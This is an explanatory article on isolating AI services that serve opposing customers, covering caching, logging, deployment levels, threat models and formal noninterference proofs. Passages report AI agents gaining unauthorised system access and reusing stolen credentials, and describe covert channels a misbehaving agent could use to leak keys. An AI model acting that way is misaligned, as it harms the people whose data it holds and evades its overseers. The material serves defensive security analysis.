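# Isolating AI systems that serve different principals: what separate deployments guarantee and what they leave open

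## What does it mean to keep AI systems for different principals apart?

Companies that offer AI models usually serve many organisations with the same models, often on the same machines, and some of those organisations are opponents. For example, a hospital might use a language model to draft appeals when an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, while the insurer uses a model from the same company to assess claims and answer appeals. The hospital does not want the insurer to learn which cases it is preparing or how it argues them, and the insurer does not want the hospital to learn at what point it will concede. Each also wants its own work to continue whatever the other does.

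This hospital and insurer are invented, but the pairing is realistic. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare for both hospitals and insurers in January 2026 (Fierce Healthcare, *JPM26*). Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, confirmed a partnership with Anthropic that July, when the hospital group Banner Health was already a customer (Becker's Payer Issues, *Optum partners with Anthropic*). Governments and companies also share suppliers. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies also use (Kelley, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026).

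A principal is the person or organisation whose instructions an AI system follows and whose interests it serves. Here the hospital is one principal and the insurer is another. The provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and runs the service. A deployment is one running installation of a model, with its hardware, software, stored data and staff access. A tenant is a customer that shares infrastructure with other customers.

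A tenant does not always correspond to a single principal. Anthropic reports in *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform* that Banner Health runs 33 hospitals and a health plan with 1.2 million members. If an organisation like that uses a single account, its hospitals and its insurer share one tenant, and isolation between tenants does not separate them.

### The path of a request

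Suppose a hospital clerk asks the model to draft an appeal for a patient whose claim the insurer has refused.

The request reaches a gateway, software that checks the hospital's access key and attaches the hospital's identity to the request. All customers of an ordinary service go through the same gateway, so every later access rule depends on the gateway identifying the customer correctly. A scheduler then picks a machine. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov describe how the hosting company Cloudflare does this. Its load balancer estimates how much text each server is handling and spreads new work evenly. Customers also share the scheduler, so a rush of claims from the insurer can lengthen the hospital's wait.

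The chosen machine runs the model on chips called GPUs, in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, and in decode, it produces the answer piece by piece. On a shared service, customers use the same GPUs and the same copy of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the serving software often processes several customers' requests in one batch.

Prefill fills the KV cache. Language models handle text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values (hence "KV") and stores them to use whenever it produces a later token. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so when a new request begins with text the model has already processed, the provider can reuse the stored numbers and compute only the rest. This is common in conversations because each new message is sent with the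 whole earlier exchange, as Cloudflare explains in *Powering the agents*.

Customers typically share the memory that holds the KV cache, while the provider's software controls who can reuse each entry. Chen and colleagues describe a cache that spans every server in a cluster and extends onto storage drives. Anthropic, in *Prompt caching*, promises that different organisations never share cache entries, even when they send identical prompts. By default, entries expire after five minutes without use, but customers can pay more to extend this to an hour. Google Cloud limits each cache to a single customer project. If a provider let the insurer reuse the hospital's entries, it would save some computation, but the insurer could tell from a faster reply that somebody had recently sent the same text.

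By this point the prompt may contain passages from a retrieval store, a database of the hospital's documents that software searches for relevant material. Customers commonly share the database software and its servers, but each has its own partition.

The model may also call tools, which are programs that look things up or carry out actions. Some run on the provider's machines. Anthropic states in *API and data retention* that it keeps data from its code execution containers for up to 30 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Other tools belong to third parties that set their own rules, and both opponents may use the same one. For example, a claims clearinghouse passes claims from hospitals to insurers. Becker's Payer Issues reports that Optum owns the largest clearinghouse, so a hospital's AI system could easily end up using a tool owned by an insurer's corporate group.

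The answer then goes back to the clerk, but parts of the request may remain in logs. The Illinois ARDC, the commission that disciplines the state's lawyers, warns them that providers often keep logs for about 30 days to detect abuse and that human moderators may read them. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when the customer has a "zero data retention" agreement. When a customer specifies a fixed format for the model's answers, Anthropic caches that format separately from the conversation. The cached format has weaker protection, so Anthropic tells health-care customers never to put patient details in it.

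Finally, the provider's staff maintain the machines and review flagged content for all customers. Anthropic's June 2026 policy for its strongest models, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, required 30-day retention but barred staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled route, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic relaxed the retention requirement in September after customers complained. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that eligible customers could again use the newest general model with zero retention, until a new system places the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

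### Why providers share at all

Customers share AI services mostly because large models are expensive to keep running. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 560 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues calculate that it needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, before counting the memory for the KV cache. A hospital that reserved eight such chips would pay for them overnight too, when few clerks are using the model. A shared service can use that idle capacity for other customers. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, likewise argues in *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) that shared platforms spread infrastructure costs over many customers, while customers who host models themselves risk paying for idle GPUs.

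Cache reuse adds to the saving. For its Claude Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. When Cloudflare got its heaviest internal users to send follow-up requests to where their text was already cached, the share of input tokens served from the cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times. Most of this benefit probably does not require customers to reuse each other's entries, since the repeated text is largely a customer's own earlier conversation. A provider can therefore save money by pooling hardware and still keep each customer's entries private.

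### Two promises that providers merge

A provider might promise the hospital that none of its data will reach the insurer. It might also promise that nothing the insurer does can affect the hospital's service. The second promise covers operational pathways, meaning any route by which activity in one deployment can affect another, such as a shared scheduler, tool, update system or administrator. Sales material tends not to distinguish between the two promises. Cohere, for instance, advertises isolation "for performance, reliability, and security".

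Either kind of separation can hold without the other. Suppose the provider encrypts the hospital's and the insurer's files under different keys and never mixes their caches or logs, but runs both services from one scheduler and updates both on the same night. No patient record passes between the two services, yet the insurer's end-of-month claims can slow the hospital's service, and a faulty update or an administrator's mistyped command can stop both appeals and claims.

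In the reverse case, the hospital and the insurer each install the model in their own building, with their own staff and no connection between them. Before starting, each loads a copy of the same file of past claims, bought from the same clearinghouse. Nothing that happens in one building can then affect the other, but both systems use the same patients' records. If the hospital had been told that its patients' data would stay out of the insurer's system, that promise was broken when the insurer loaded the file, and using separate machines did not prevent it.

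Zero data retention is a separate promise that limits how long the provider keeps the hospital's text. It does not determine who shares the machines while they process the text, or who can interrupt those machines.

### Four levels of separation

Providers sell separation in roughly four levels.

| Level | Whose work runs on the machines | Who operates them | Network connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
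| Logical separation | Many customers' | The provider | Yes |
| Dedicated deployment | One customer's | The provider or a cloud company | Yes |
| Customer-run installation | One customer's | The customer | Usually |
| Air gap | One customer's | The customer, or staff it admits to the site | None |

Logical separation uses software rules to keep customers apart on shared machines. Anthropic's ordinary Claude service works this way. A hospital can get a special account for handling patient records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and Anthropic's software then rejects any request that uses a feature the agreement doesn't cover. Within one organisation, Anthropic also separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of the account, which would help a company with both a hospital arm and an insurance arm. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, however, caches are separated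 only by organisation.

In a dedicated deployment, the machines serve only one customer. When Cohere launched Model Vault in January 2026, it said that customers share no infrastructure components. However, Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview* lists separate load balancers, inference servers and GPUs for each customer, but a shared login system and shared underlying computing nodes, processors and memory. By the strict definition, only part of this product is dedicated. Cohere also installs the updates, so it has an operational pathway into every vault.

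Dedicated machines can also stand in the customer's own building. On 2 December 2026 Amazon announced, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres through a product called AWS AI Factories. OpenAI's models are coming to it as well, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the customer supplies the site, power and network connection, while Amazon's cloud division, AWS, deploys and operates the system. AWS promises that its operators cannot reach the data, but it still manages the machines, so the operational pathway stays open.

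In a customer-run installation, the customer takes over that work too. Besides Model Vault, Cohere offers a private option, listed in *AI on your terms*, in which customers run its models on their own premises or in an isolated section of a commercial cloud. In the cloud version, the hospital would control the software, but another company would still own and maintain the hardware.

An air gap removes the network connection. Google Cloud offers hardware and software, including generative AI models, that run "completely disconnected from the public internet and Google Cloud" (*Google Distributed Cloud*). In June 2026, Palantir and NVIDIA introduced an air-gapped system for US government agencies. The agencies can train NVIDIA's open models on their own data, run them on isolated machines and keep the resulting weights (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*).

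One service can combine several levels of separation. *Model Vault with North* describes how a Cohere customer can keep its AI agents, tools and documents on its own network and send only the model's work to a vault that Cohere runs. A hospital that chose this would run its own retrieval store while Cohere ran the model, so it would need to ask about each stage separately. More separation generally costs more. The Illinois ARDC tells lawyers that shared environments cost less but carry a greater risk of leaks between customers, and that isolated ones suit highly sensitive data better.

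### Guarantees and precautions

A guarantee rules out a specific effect in every case that its stated assumptions cover, whereas a precaution makes the effect less likely or blocks only the cases that someone anticipated.

A provider can mistake a precaution for a guarantee, as Cloudflare did with one of its models. In October 2026 it disclosed, in *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model*, that a configuration mismatch had triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that served the model, and exposed cached data across requests. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports that Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and assumed that SGLang would reject any prompt that was too long. SGLang did not, and 155 answers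 could contain text from other customers' requests.

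## Whom is the separation meant to stop?

The customers who may have received other people's text from Cloudflare's faulty cache did nothing to obtain it. Someone who wants the hospital's text will look for other routes, and the routes open to them depend on who they are. For example, a rule that stops the insurer from reusing the hospital's cache entries does not stop an engineer who administers the machine that holds them.

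Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, which describes who the adversary is, what it can observe or change, and what it wants. An adversary here is any party whose reach the hospital wants to limit, even if that party is not hostile, so it can be a company the hospital pays and mostly trusts.

An adversary's goal usually threatens one of three properties. Confidentiality fails if the insurer reads the list of appeals the hospital is preparing. Integrity fails if someone alters the hospital's stored documents so that the model drafts appeals from an outdated treatment guideline. Availability fails if the service is down on the day of the filing deadline.

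### Six adversaries

The insurer is the most obvious adversary. As another tenant of the same service, it can send its own requests and time the answers. Access rules stop it from opening the hospital's files, but it can still benefit from faults in those rules, learn something from response times, or slow the service down by sending a lot of work. A dedicated deployment closes these routes if the machines really are dedicated, which is only partly true of Cohere's vaults. Shared tools are harder to deal with because they can reveal information wherever the model runs. If the hospital's system looks up claims through a clearinghouse that belongs to the insurer's corporate group, the pattern of lookups could show which refusals the hospital plans to contest.

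An outside intruder may want patient records to sell or hold for ransom. The simplest way in is a stolen access key, because the gateway treats anyone who presents the hospital's key as the hospital. Neither dedicated machines nor ordinary encryption helps against this. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises strong encryption for data in storage and in transit. That protects against a stolen disk or a tapped line, but the service still decrypts the data for anyone who logs in. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

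The intruder could also break into the provider and reach many customers at once. If the hospital runs the model itself, a break-in at the provider no longer exposes the hospital's records. But the hospital has to defend the machines, and it may be worse at this than the provider. With an air gap, the intruder has to get into the building, recruit someone inside, or hide something in an update that staff carry in.

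The provider's staff include people who might be curious, careless or open to a bribe. Whoever administers a machine can in principle read the text it processes, so providers limit this with rules and tools. Under the June 2026 policy in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, approved reviewers can open a stored conversation only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The review tool also blocks copying and downloading. A dedicated deployment does little to reduce this risk, since the provider's or cloud company's staff still run it. A customer-run installation removes their access, but the hospital's own administrators then have it instead.

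The provider as a company is a separate adversary from its staff because it can change the policy that a curious employee would break by reading the hospital's prompts. The company might want customers' data to improve its models or to build a product that competes with one of theirs. On both shared and dedicated machines, the contract is the main safeguard against this. If the customer runs the installation, the provider receives only what the software sends back, and with an air gap it receives nothing. In either case, the provider can still stop supplying new versions.

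A state with legal power over the provider can order it to hand over or keep any data it can access. Anthropic's June policy exempts data from the 30-day deletion rule when the law requires the company to keep it. A state can also cut off the service. According to Rallies' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Anthropic Models*, a brief item on an investor site, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models worldwide after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. If the hospital runs the model in-house, the provider has no copy of the data to hand over, but the hospital's own government can still demand the data from the hospital.

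The AI system itself is already inside the boundary. The hospital's agent needs access to patient records, tools and login details to draft and file appeals. If it acts against its instructions, it can misuse all of these, and separation from other tenants does not prevent that. An air gap would stop it from sending a patient's file to an outside address, but not from deleting the file. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An agent working for the insurer could also misbehave, and to the hospital it would look like another tenant, though perhaps a more persistent one than a human clerk.

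The table lists what each adversary can still reach at each level of separation. Here, a customer-run installation is one on the hospital's own premises. If it ran in a rented cloud instead, the cloud company and its staff would have some of the access shown for the provider.

| Adversary | Logical separation | Dedicated deployment | Customer-run installation | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Response times, faults in access rules, shared capacity, shared tools | Shared tools and any parts that are still shared | Shared tools | No live route |
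| Outside intruder | Whatever a stolen key opens, and the provider's systems | Whatever a stolen key opens, and the provider's management systems | The hospital's own network | The building, its staff and incoming updates |
| Provider's staff | Text in use and in storage, within company rules | The same | Only what the hospital shows them for support | Only what the hospital shows them on site |
| Provider as a company | Everything it processes, within the contract | The same | What the software sends back, and the content and supply of updates | The content and supply of updates |
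| State with power over the provider | Whatever the provider can reach or switch off | The same | Whatever the software sends back, and the supply of updates | The supply of updates |
| The AI system itself | The hospital's data and tools, and the internet if connected | The same | The same | The hospital's data and tools on site |

Moving from shared to dedicated machines protects mainly against other tenants, and somewhat against intruders who get in through the provider. It does little for a customer mainly worried about the provider itself.

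### When customers distrust the provider

Some large companies treat the provider as an adversary. The trade press covered this widely in September 2026, drawing on a single article, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. It described growing "paranoia" over whether Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their customers' intellectual property.

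Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) describes three companies' precautions with Anthropic's models. The chip maker Nvidia limits them to less sensitive tasks and relies on its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, has barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, has asked Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it offers Anthropic's models in that software. It matters that the guarantee be irrevocable because Anthropic had changed its retention terms only three months earlier.

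That change prompted much of the distrust. OpenAI was suspected instead of training models on user data to help solve a mathematics problem. Reuters reports this as a claim and describes no confirmed case of either company misusing a customer's property. None of the five companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the account rests on The Information's reporting.

Some of the firms that raised concerns also have something to sell. Palantir and Nvidia offer their air-gapped system to government agencies, and Microsoft has used the worries to pitch isolated cloud environments and its own AI products. Nvidia's position is mixed, since it has also made its first deal with Anthropic, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia cuts deals with Palantir, Anthropic and Firefly Aerospace*. But commercial interest probably doesn't explain everything, because a company that keeps a capable model away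 from sensitive work loses the model's help with that work.

Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI says that it doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic says it kept enterprise data because attackers can spread serious misuse over many sessions and accounts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through.

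Both companies do collect metadata, information about how customers use the service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* found little public detail about what this metadata contains. OpenAI says it uses metadata to understand how customers use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its usage data. The hospital could not learn from either answer whether, for instance, the provider can see a sudden rise in appeals against one insurer.

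Their other answer is to monitor for misuse without letting employees read the text. On 19 August 2026, while Anthropic still required retention, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two approaches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the design in outline:

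1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls.
2. Automated software looks for signs of misuse across related requests.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem but does not see the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal against a penalty.

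Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for human review if the software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI had not published the technical details at that point. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders therefore could not check whether the system worked without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

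Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened it as a public beta in late November. It stores the conversations in the customer's cloud account. One customer quoted by Anthropic says that it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, and Pogorelec reports that no employee of Anthropic or of the cloud company can review the conversations. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the hospital also has to decide whether it trusts that company. In Anthropic's September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review were separate options, so a hospital that wanted all three would have to turn on each one.

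These systems do a lot to limit the provider's staff, but less to limit the provider as a company. The provider still writes the monitoring software, and on its own service it also runs the machines that process the prompts, so it could in principle change what the software does. OpenAI is testing a possible remedy called Private Inference in a pilot that began with a small group of customers in November 2026. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted inside isolated hardware that OpenAI cannot see into. The hardware also supports attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, so customers need not rely only on OpenAI's word. If Private Inference works as intended, it would remove much of the provider's access without moving the machines to the customer.

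### Improving one property can harm another

The dispute over retention shows how protection against one adversary can weaken protection against another. If the provider deletes the hospital's conversations immediately, the provider's staff have less to read. But Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief with the hospital's key could then go unnoticed for longer, reading records and perhaps altering them, which would harm both confidentiality and integrity. Anthropic had its own policy to defend when it wrote this, but OpenAI, which was advertising the opposite policy, agrees that some serious risks show up only across several interactions.

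Strict confidentiality can also reduce availability. Willing reports that health-care providers and other regulated firms could not adopt Anthropic's strongest models while the retention rule applied, because storing the data would have broken their privacy obligations. Similarly, if only the hospital holds the encryption key to its stored conversations and then loses it, nobody can recover them.

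Dedicated machines protect the hospital from the insurer's end-of-month rush, but they can make a hardware failure worse. A large shared service can move work to other machines, whereas a hospital with a single set of eight GPUs may have to wait for a repair. It could buy a second set, but that would roughly double the cost.

An air gap can both harm and protect integrity. The hospital's staff have to carry in every update by hand, so a known security flaw may stay unpatched for longer than it would on a connected service. The delay can help when an update is faulty, because other customers may discover the fault before the hospital installs it.

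## What would a guarantee of isolation have to say?

The hospital could confirm every measure its provider lists, such as private caches or dedicated machines, and still not know whether the insurer can learn something through an unlisted route. Between 1973 and 1982, computer scientists worked out how to state a guarantee that also covers such routes, and later researchers proved versions of it for real systems.

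### Confinement

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Suppose the hospital buys a program that estimates whether an appeal will succeed, and the program's author secretly works for the insurer. The program needs the case files to do its job, so access rules can't withhold them. The hospital can see the program's estimates, so it will have evidence if they are bad, but it will usually see no sign that the program has leaked the files.

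Some of the leaks Lampson lists are obvious, such as the program saving the files where its owner can open them or sending the owner a message. The program could also encode data in the bill, for instance in the last digits of the charge. It could send the owner one bit at a time by opening and closing a file that the owner can't open while the program has it open. Or it could vary how hard it works the machine, and the owner could read the pattern from the speed of another program on the same machine.

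Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes like the last one, which nobody designed to carry information. Later authors also use the term for the file trick.

Lampson's simplest rule is that a confined program may not call any other program. This stops leaks but is impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. A looser rule permits calls to programs that are confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system then has to be trustworthy, so its designers must find and block every channel. He doubted that any rigorous method could find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

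### Behaving like separate machines

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) starts instead from separate machines with a few visible wires between them, where isolation is easy to understand. It proposes a separation kernel, a small piece of system software that lets several programs share one machine while each program's surroundings look exactly like a machine of its own. If no program can detect the difference, the shared machine keeps the security of the separate ones.

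To prove this, Rushby sets conditions on every operation. When the kernel carries out an operation for the hospital, the hospital's part of the machine must change just as it would on a private machine, and the insurer's part must not change. Further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

Most systems need some permitted connections. The hospital and the insurer, for example, have to exchange claims. To show that there are no other connections, Rushby proposes to "cut the wires". Programs on one machine communicate through some shared object, such as an area of memory that one writes and the other reads. The verifier replaces that object with a separate copy for each side and tries to prove that the two sides are now completely isolated. If the proof succeeds, the shared object was the only connection.

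Rushby describes a working kernel of this kind, which a British military research establishment had built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up only about 5,000 words of memory, partly because it banned direct memory access (DMA) and did no scheduling. DMA lets devices read and write memory without passing through the usual protection. Without scheduling, each program ran until it yielded the processor. Rushby considered denial of service a matter of reliability rather than security in this system. A hospital on such a machine would have no guarantee that its work could continue, and any program with a clock could measure how long the others had held the processor.

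### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a definition that applies to any system, even a manual one. They model a system as a machine with a state. Users issue commands, which can change the state, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state.

Let w be any sequence of commands from all users. Let purge_A(w) be the same sequence with A's commands deleted, and let view_B(w) be what B sees after w. Then A does not interfere with B if

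view_B(w) = view_B(purge_A(w)) for every possible sequence w.

In words, if we remove everything A did, B's observations stay the same.

Suppose the provider numbers all requests with a single counter and returns the number with each answer. The hospital sends two requests, then the insurer sends one and sees the number 3. Without the hospital's requests, it would have seen 1, so the hospital interferes with the insurer. If each customer has its own counter, the insurer sees 1 however many requests the hospital sends.

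Noninterference is defined in one direction at a time. If the hospital does not interfere with the insurer, the insurer cannot learn what the hospital is doing. If the insurer does not interfere with the hospital, it cannot alter the hospital's answers. It also cannot delay them, provided the model counts arrival times as part of what the hospital sees. Noninterference in both directions covers information leaks and operational pathways. It does not cover a file of patient records that both sides loaded before they started, because no command moved that file between them.

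The definition is sometimes too strict. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the example of a stream cipher, which encrypts data bit by bit. If the insurer can see the hospital's encrypted traffic, the hospital's actions change what the insurer sees. The definition counts this as interference, even though the insurer can't read any of the traffic.

Noninterference is a claim about pairs of possible runs of a system, so nobody can establish it by watching one run. Suppose a log shows that the insurer's request received the number 1. Separate counters would produce that result, but so would a shared counter if the hospital had sent nothing beforehand. The log doesn't record what the insurer would have seen if the hospital had sent a request first, which is where the two systems differ. A provider's clean audit log is therefore weak evidence of isolation. Engineers can do better by running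 the system twice, with and without the hospital's commands. If the insurer's view changes, they have disproved noninterference, but if it doesn't, they have checked only one pair of runs out of a practically unlimited number.

For the same reason, a list of forbidden behaviours cannot capture the property, as *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out. It adds that security properties tend to get lost as engineers turn a design into working software step by step. For example, a design might let the provider run the insurer's request on either of two machines, without specifying how to choose. A programmer could have the system pick whichever machine the hospital isn't using. The finished system does nothing the design forbids, but the insurer can now tell which machine the hospital is using.

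### How much difference is too much?

Response times on a real AI service vary by chance, so two runs will rarely look identical even if the hospital has no influence. The natural solution is to compare probabilities. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) define security for shared AI services this way and use the definition to prove that the allowed leakage limits what tenants can gain from each other's cached text.

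Their definition compares a world where the hospital sends text that other customers also use with one where it sends random text of the same length. The insurer's view is the full record of its own requests over a period, including when each piece of every answer arrived and what it cost. The service is secure to level ε (epsilon) if the distributions of that view in the two worlds differ by at most ε in total variation, whatever the other customers are doing.

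For distributions P and Q over a list of possible observations x, total variation is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose the insurer sends a text to find out whether the hospital has recently sent the same one. The reply is fast 70% of the time if the hospital has, and 20% of the time if it hasn't. The total variation between the distributions of reply speed in these two cases is ½(|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5.

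The insurer's best strategy is to answer "yes" whenever the reply is fast. The insurer's advantage is the probability that it answers "yes" when the correct answer is yes, minus the probability that it answers "yes" when the correct answer is no. Here that is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, the same as the total variation. The best possible strategy's advantage always equals the total variation, so a limit on ε limits the insurer's advantage under any analysis of the same observations.

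An insurer that had thought "yes" and "no" equally likely would now guess correctly 75% of the time instead of 50%. Sun and Xiao also give a bound for more than two candidates. If the most likely candidate has probability m beforehand, and the views under any two candidates differ by at most T, the chance of a correct guess is at most m + (1 − m)T. With ten equally likely candidates and T = 0.1, the chance is at most 19%, up from 10%.

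A guarantee also has to specify whether ε applies to one request or to everything the insurer records. If ε is 0.01 for each request, the total over 100 independent requests can reach about 0.63. A useful promise to the hospital might be that, whatever the hospital does in a month, the distribution of everything the insurer can record from its own account that month changes by at most 0.01.

### When someone inside helps

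When the insurer times replies to learn what the hospital has sent, it is using a side channel, since nobody at the hospital is trying to tell it anything. With a covert channel, something on the hospital's side deliberately sends the information, such as Lampson's dishonest program or an AI agent acting against its instructions. The sender can choose the most visible signal and repeat it as often as necessary. A guarantee against covert channels also covers side channels, because if no deliberate action can change what the insurer sees, no innocent one can either.

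Cooperation makes even a noisy signal useful. Suppose a program in the hospital's deployment can either load a shared machine or leave it idle, and does one or the other 100 times a second. The insurer's program measures its own speed, reads each signal as a 1 or a 0, and gets 10% of them wrong. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel, in bits per signal, as

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

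and p is the error rate. For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469, so each signal carries about 0.531 bits and the channel carries about 53 bits a second. A 256-bit encryption key, which might open all the hospital's stored files, would cross in about five seconds. This assumes ideal error correction, errors that are independent of each other, and a sender and receiver who keep in step, so a real attack would take somewhat longer.

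If the error rate is 45%, each reading is barely better than a coin toss, and the insurer's advantage on each signal is only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The channel still carries about 0.72 bits a second, so the key crosses in about six minutes. Lampson recognized in 1973 that a suitable code can get information through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

He also suggested limiting a channel's capacity, which is easier than closing the channel completely. If the provider allowed the visible load to change only once a minute, the channel with 10% errors would carry about half a bit a minute. A page of 2,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, would take three weeks to cross instead of five minutes. But the key would still cross in about eight hours, so limiting capacity protects long documents much better than it protects their keys.

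### Proofs about real systems

The main proof of this kind covers seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs). In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved an information-flow theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. Most earlier proofs covered hand-written models of a kernel, so the code itself could still contain mistakes.

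seL4 can divide a machine into partitions, and whoever sets it up decides which partitions may send information to which. The theorem compares two runs. Suppose the hospital and the insurer each have a partition, with no permitted route from the hospital's to the insurer's. At the start, the runs agree on the scheduler's state, the insurer's partition and any partition that may send information to it. They can differ in the hospital's files. However many steps the machine then takes, the insurer's partition stays the same in both runs. This holds even if all the programs are malicious, work together and know the kernel's code.

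Unlike Goguen and Meseguer's definition, this one doesn't delete the hospital's actions. The partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that everyone may know, so only what the hospital did during its turn needs to stay hidden, and the theorem guarantees that it does.

The team first proved the theorem for a formal specification of the kernel, then carried it over to the C code using an earlier proof that the code does only what the specification allows. To ensure that the property would still hold for the code, they removed from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could see. The work took about 51 person-months, on top of about 25 person-years for the earlier proof.

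It also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. A partition that gave up its own reference could therefore tell whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel by requiring an extra reference that no partition can delete.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the theorem's assumptions for current versions. The table combines them with those in the original paper.

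| Area | What the proof assumes | What this means for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model describes, and no device misuses direct memory access | GPUs normally use direct memory access, so they would need their own proof or protection |
| Configuration | Whoever sets up the partitions grants the right permissions, turns off all interrupts except the timer and adds the extra references | A single wrong permission could open a route from the hospital to the insurer |
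| Low-level code | A few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | People have to review this code by other means |
| Timing | The proof covers stored information but not how long operations take | The insurer could still learn from response times |

The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but automatic checks now cover the compiler's output on some types of processor. Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, announced in August on its news page *2026* (2026) that the confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors. In June the company had relaxed the rule that each partition's share of time must stay fixed while the system runs, so a system can now switch between several schedules, for example one for start-up and one for normal operation. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists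 a version for processors with several cores as work in progress.

Even the relaxed rule fits poorly with a shared AI service, where one customer's idle capacity goes to another. The insurer can tell when the hospital is quiet if its own share of the machine grows at those times.

Amazon has brought a similar proof into commercial use. Its cloud runs customers' virtual machines, software copies of a computer that share one physical machine, under a program called a hypervisor. Researchers at Columbia Engineering (2021) had already developed a verified hypervisor, SeKVM. In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a proof for the component that isolates virtual machines on Amazon's Graviton5 processors. The proof shows that a virtual machine's private state stays hidden from the others, except for information the system deliberately releases. The component became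 generally available in June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) explains that the proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that it assumes the compiler and hardware are correct.

This is strong evidence about the boundary between virtual machines, but not about isolation within one. If the provider sends both the hospital's and the insurer's requests to one copy of the model in the same virtual machine, keeping the two customers apart depends on the serving software, which the proof doesn't cover.

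Proofs for serving software may become practical. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people still have to trust, including the statement of what the software should do and a model of the processor.

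### From "no connection" to "no information flow"

A provider might truthfully tell the hospital that it has built no connection between the hospital's deployment and the insurer's, but information could still flow between them.

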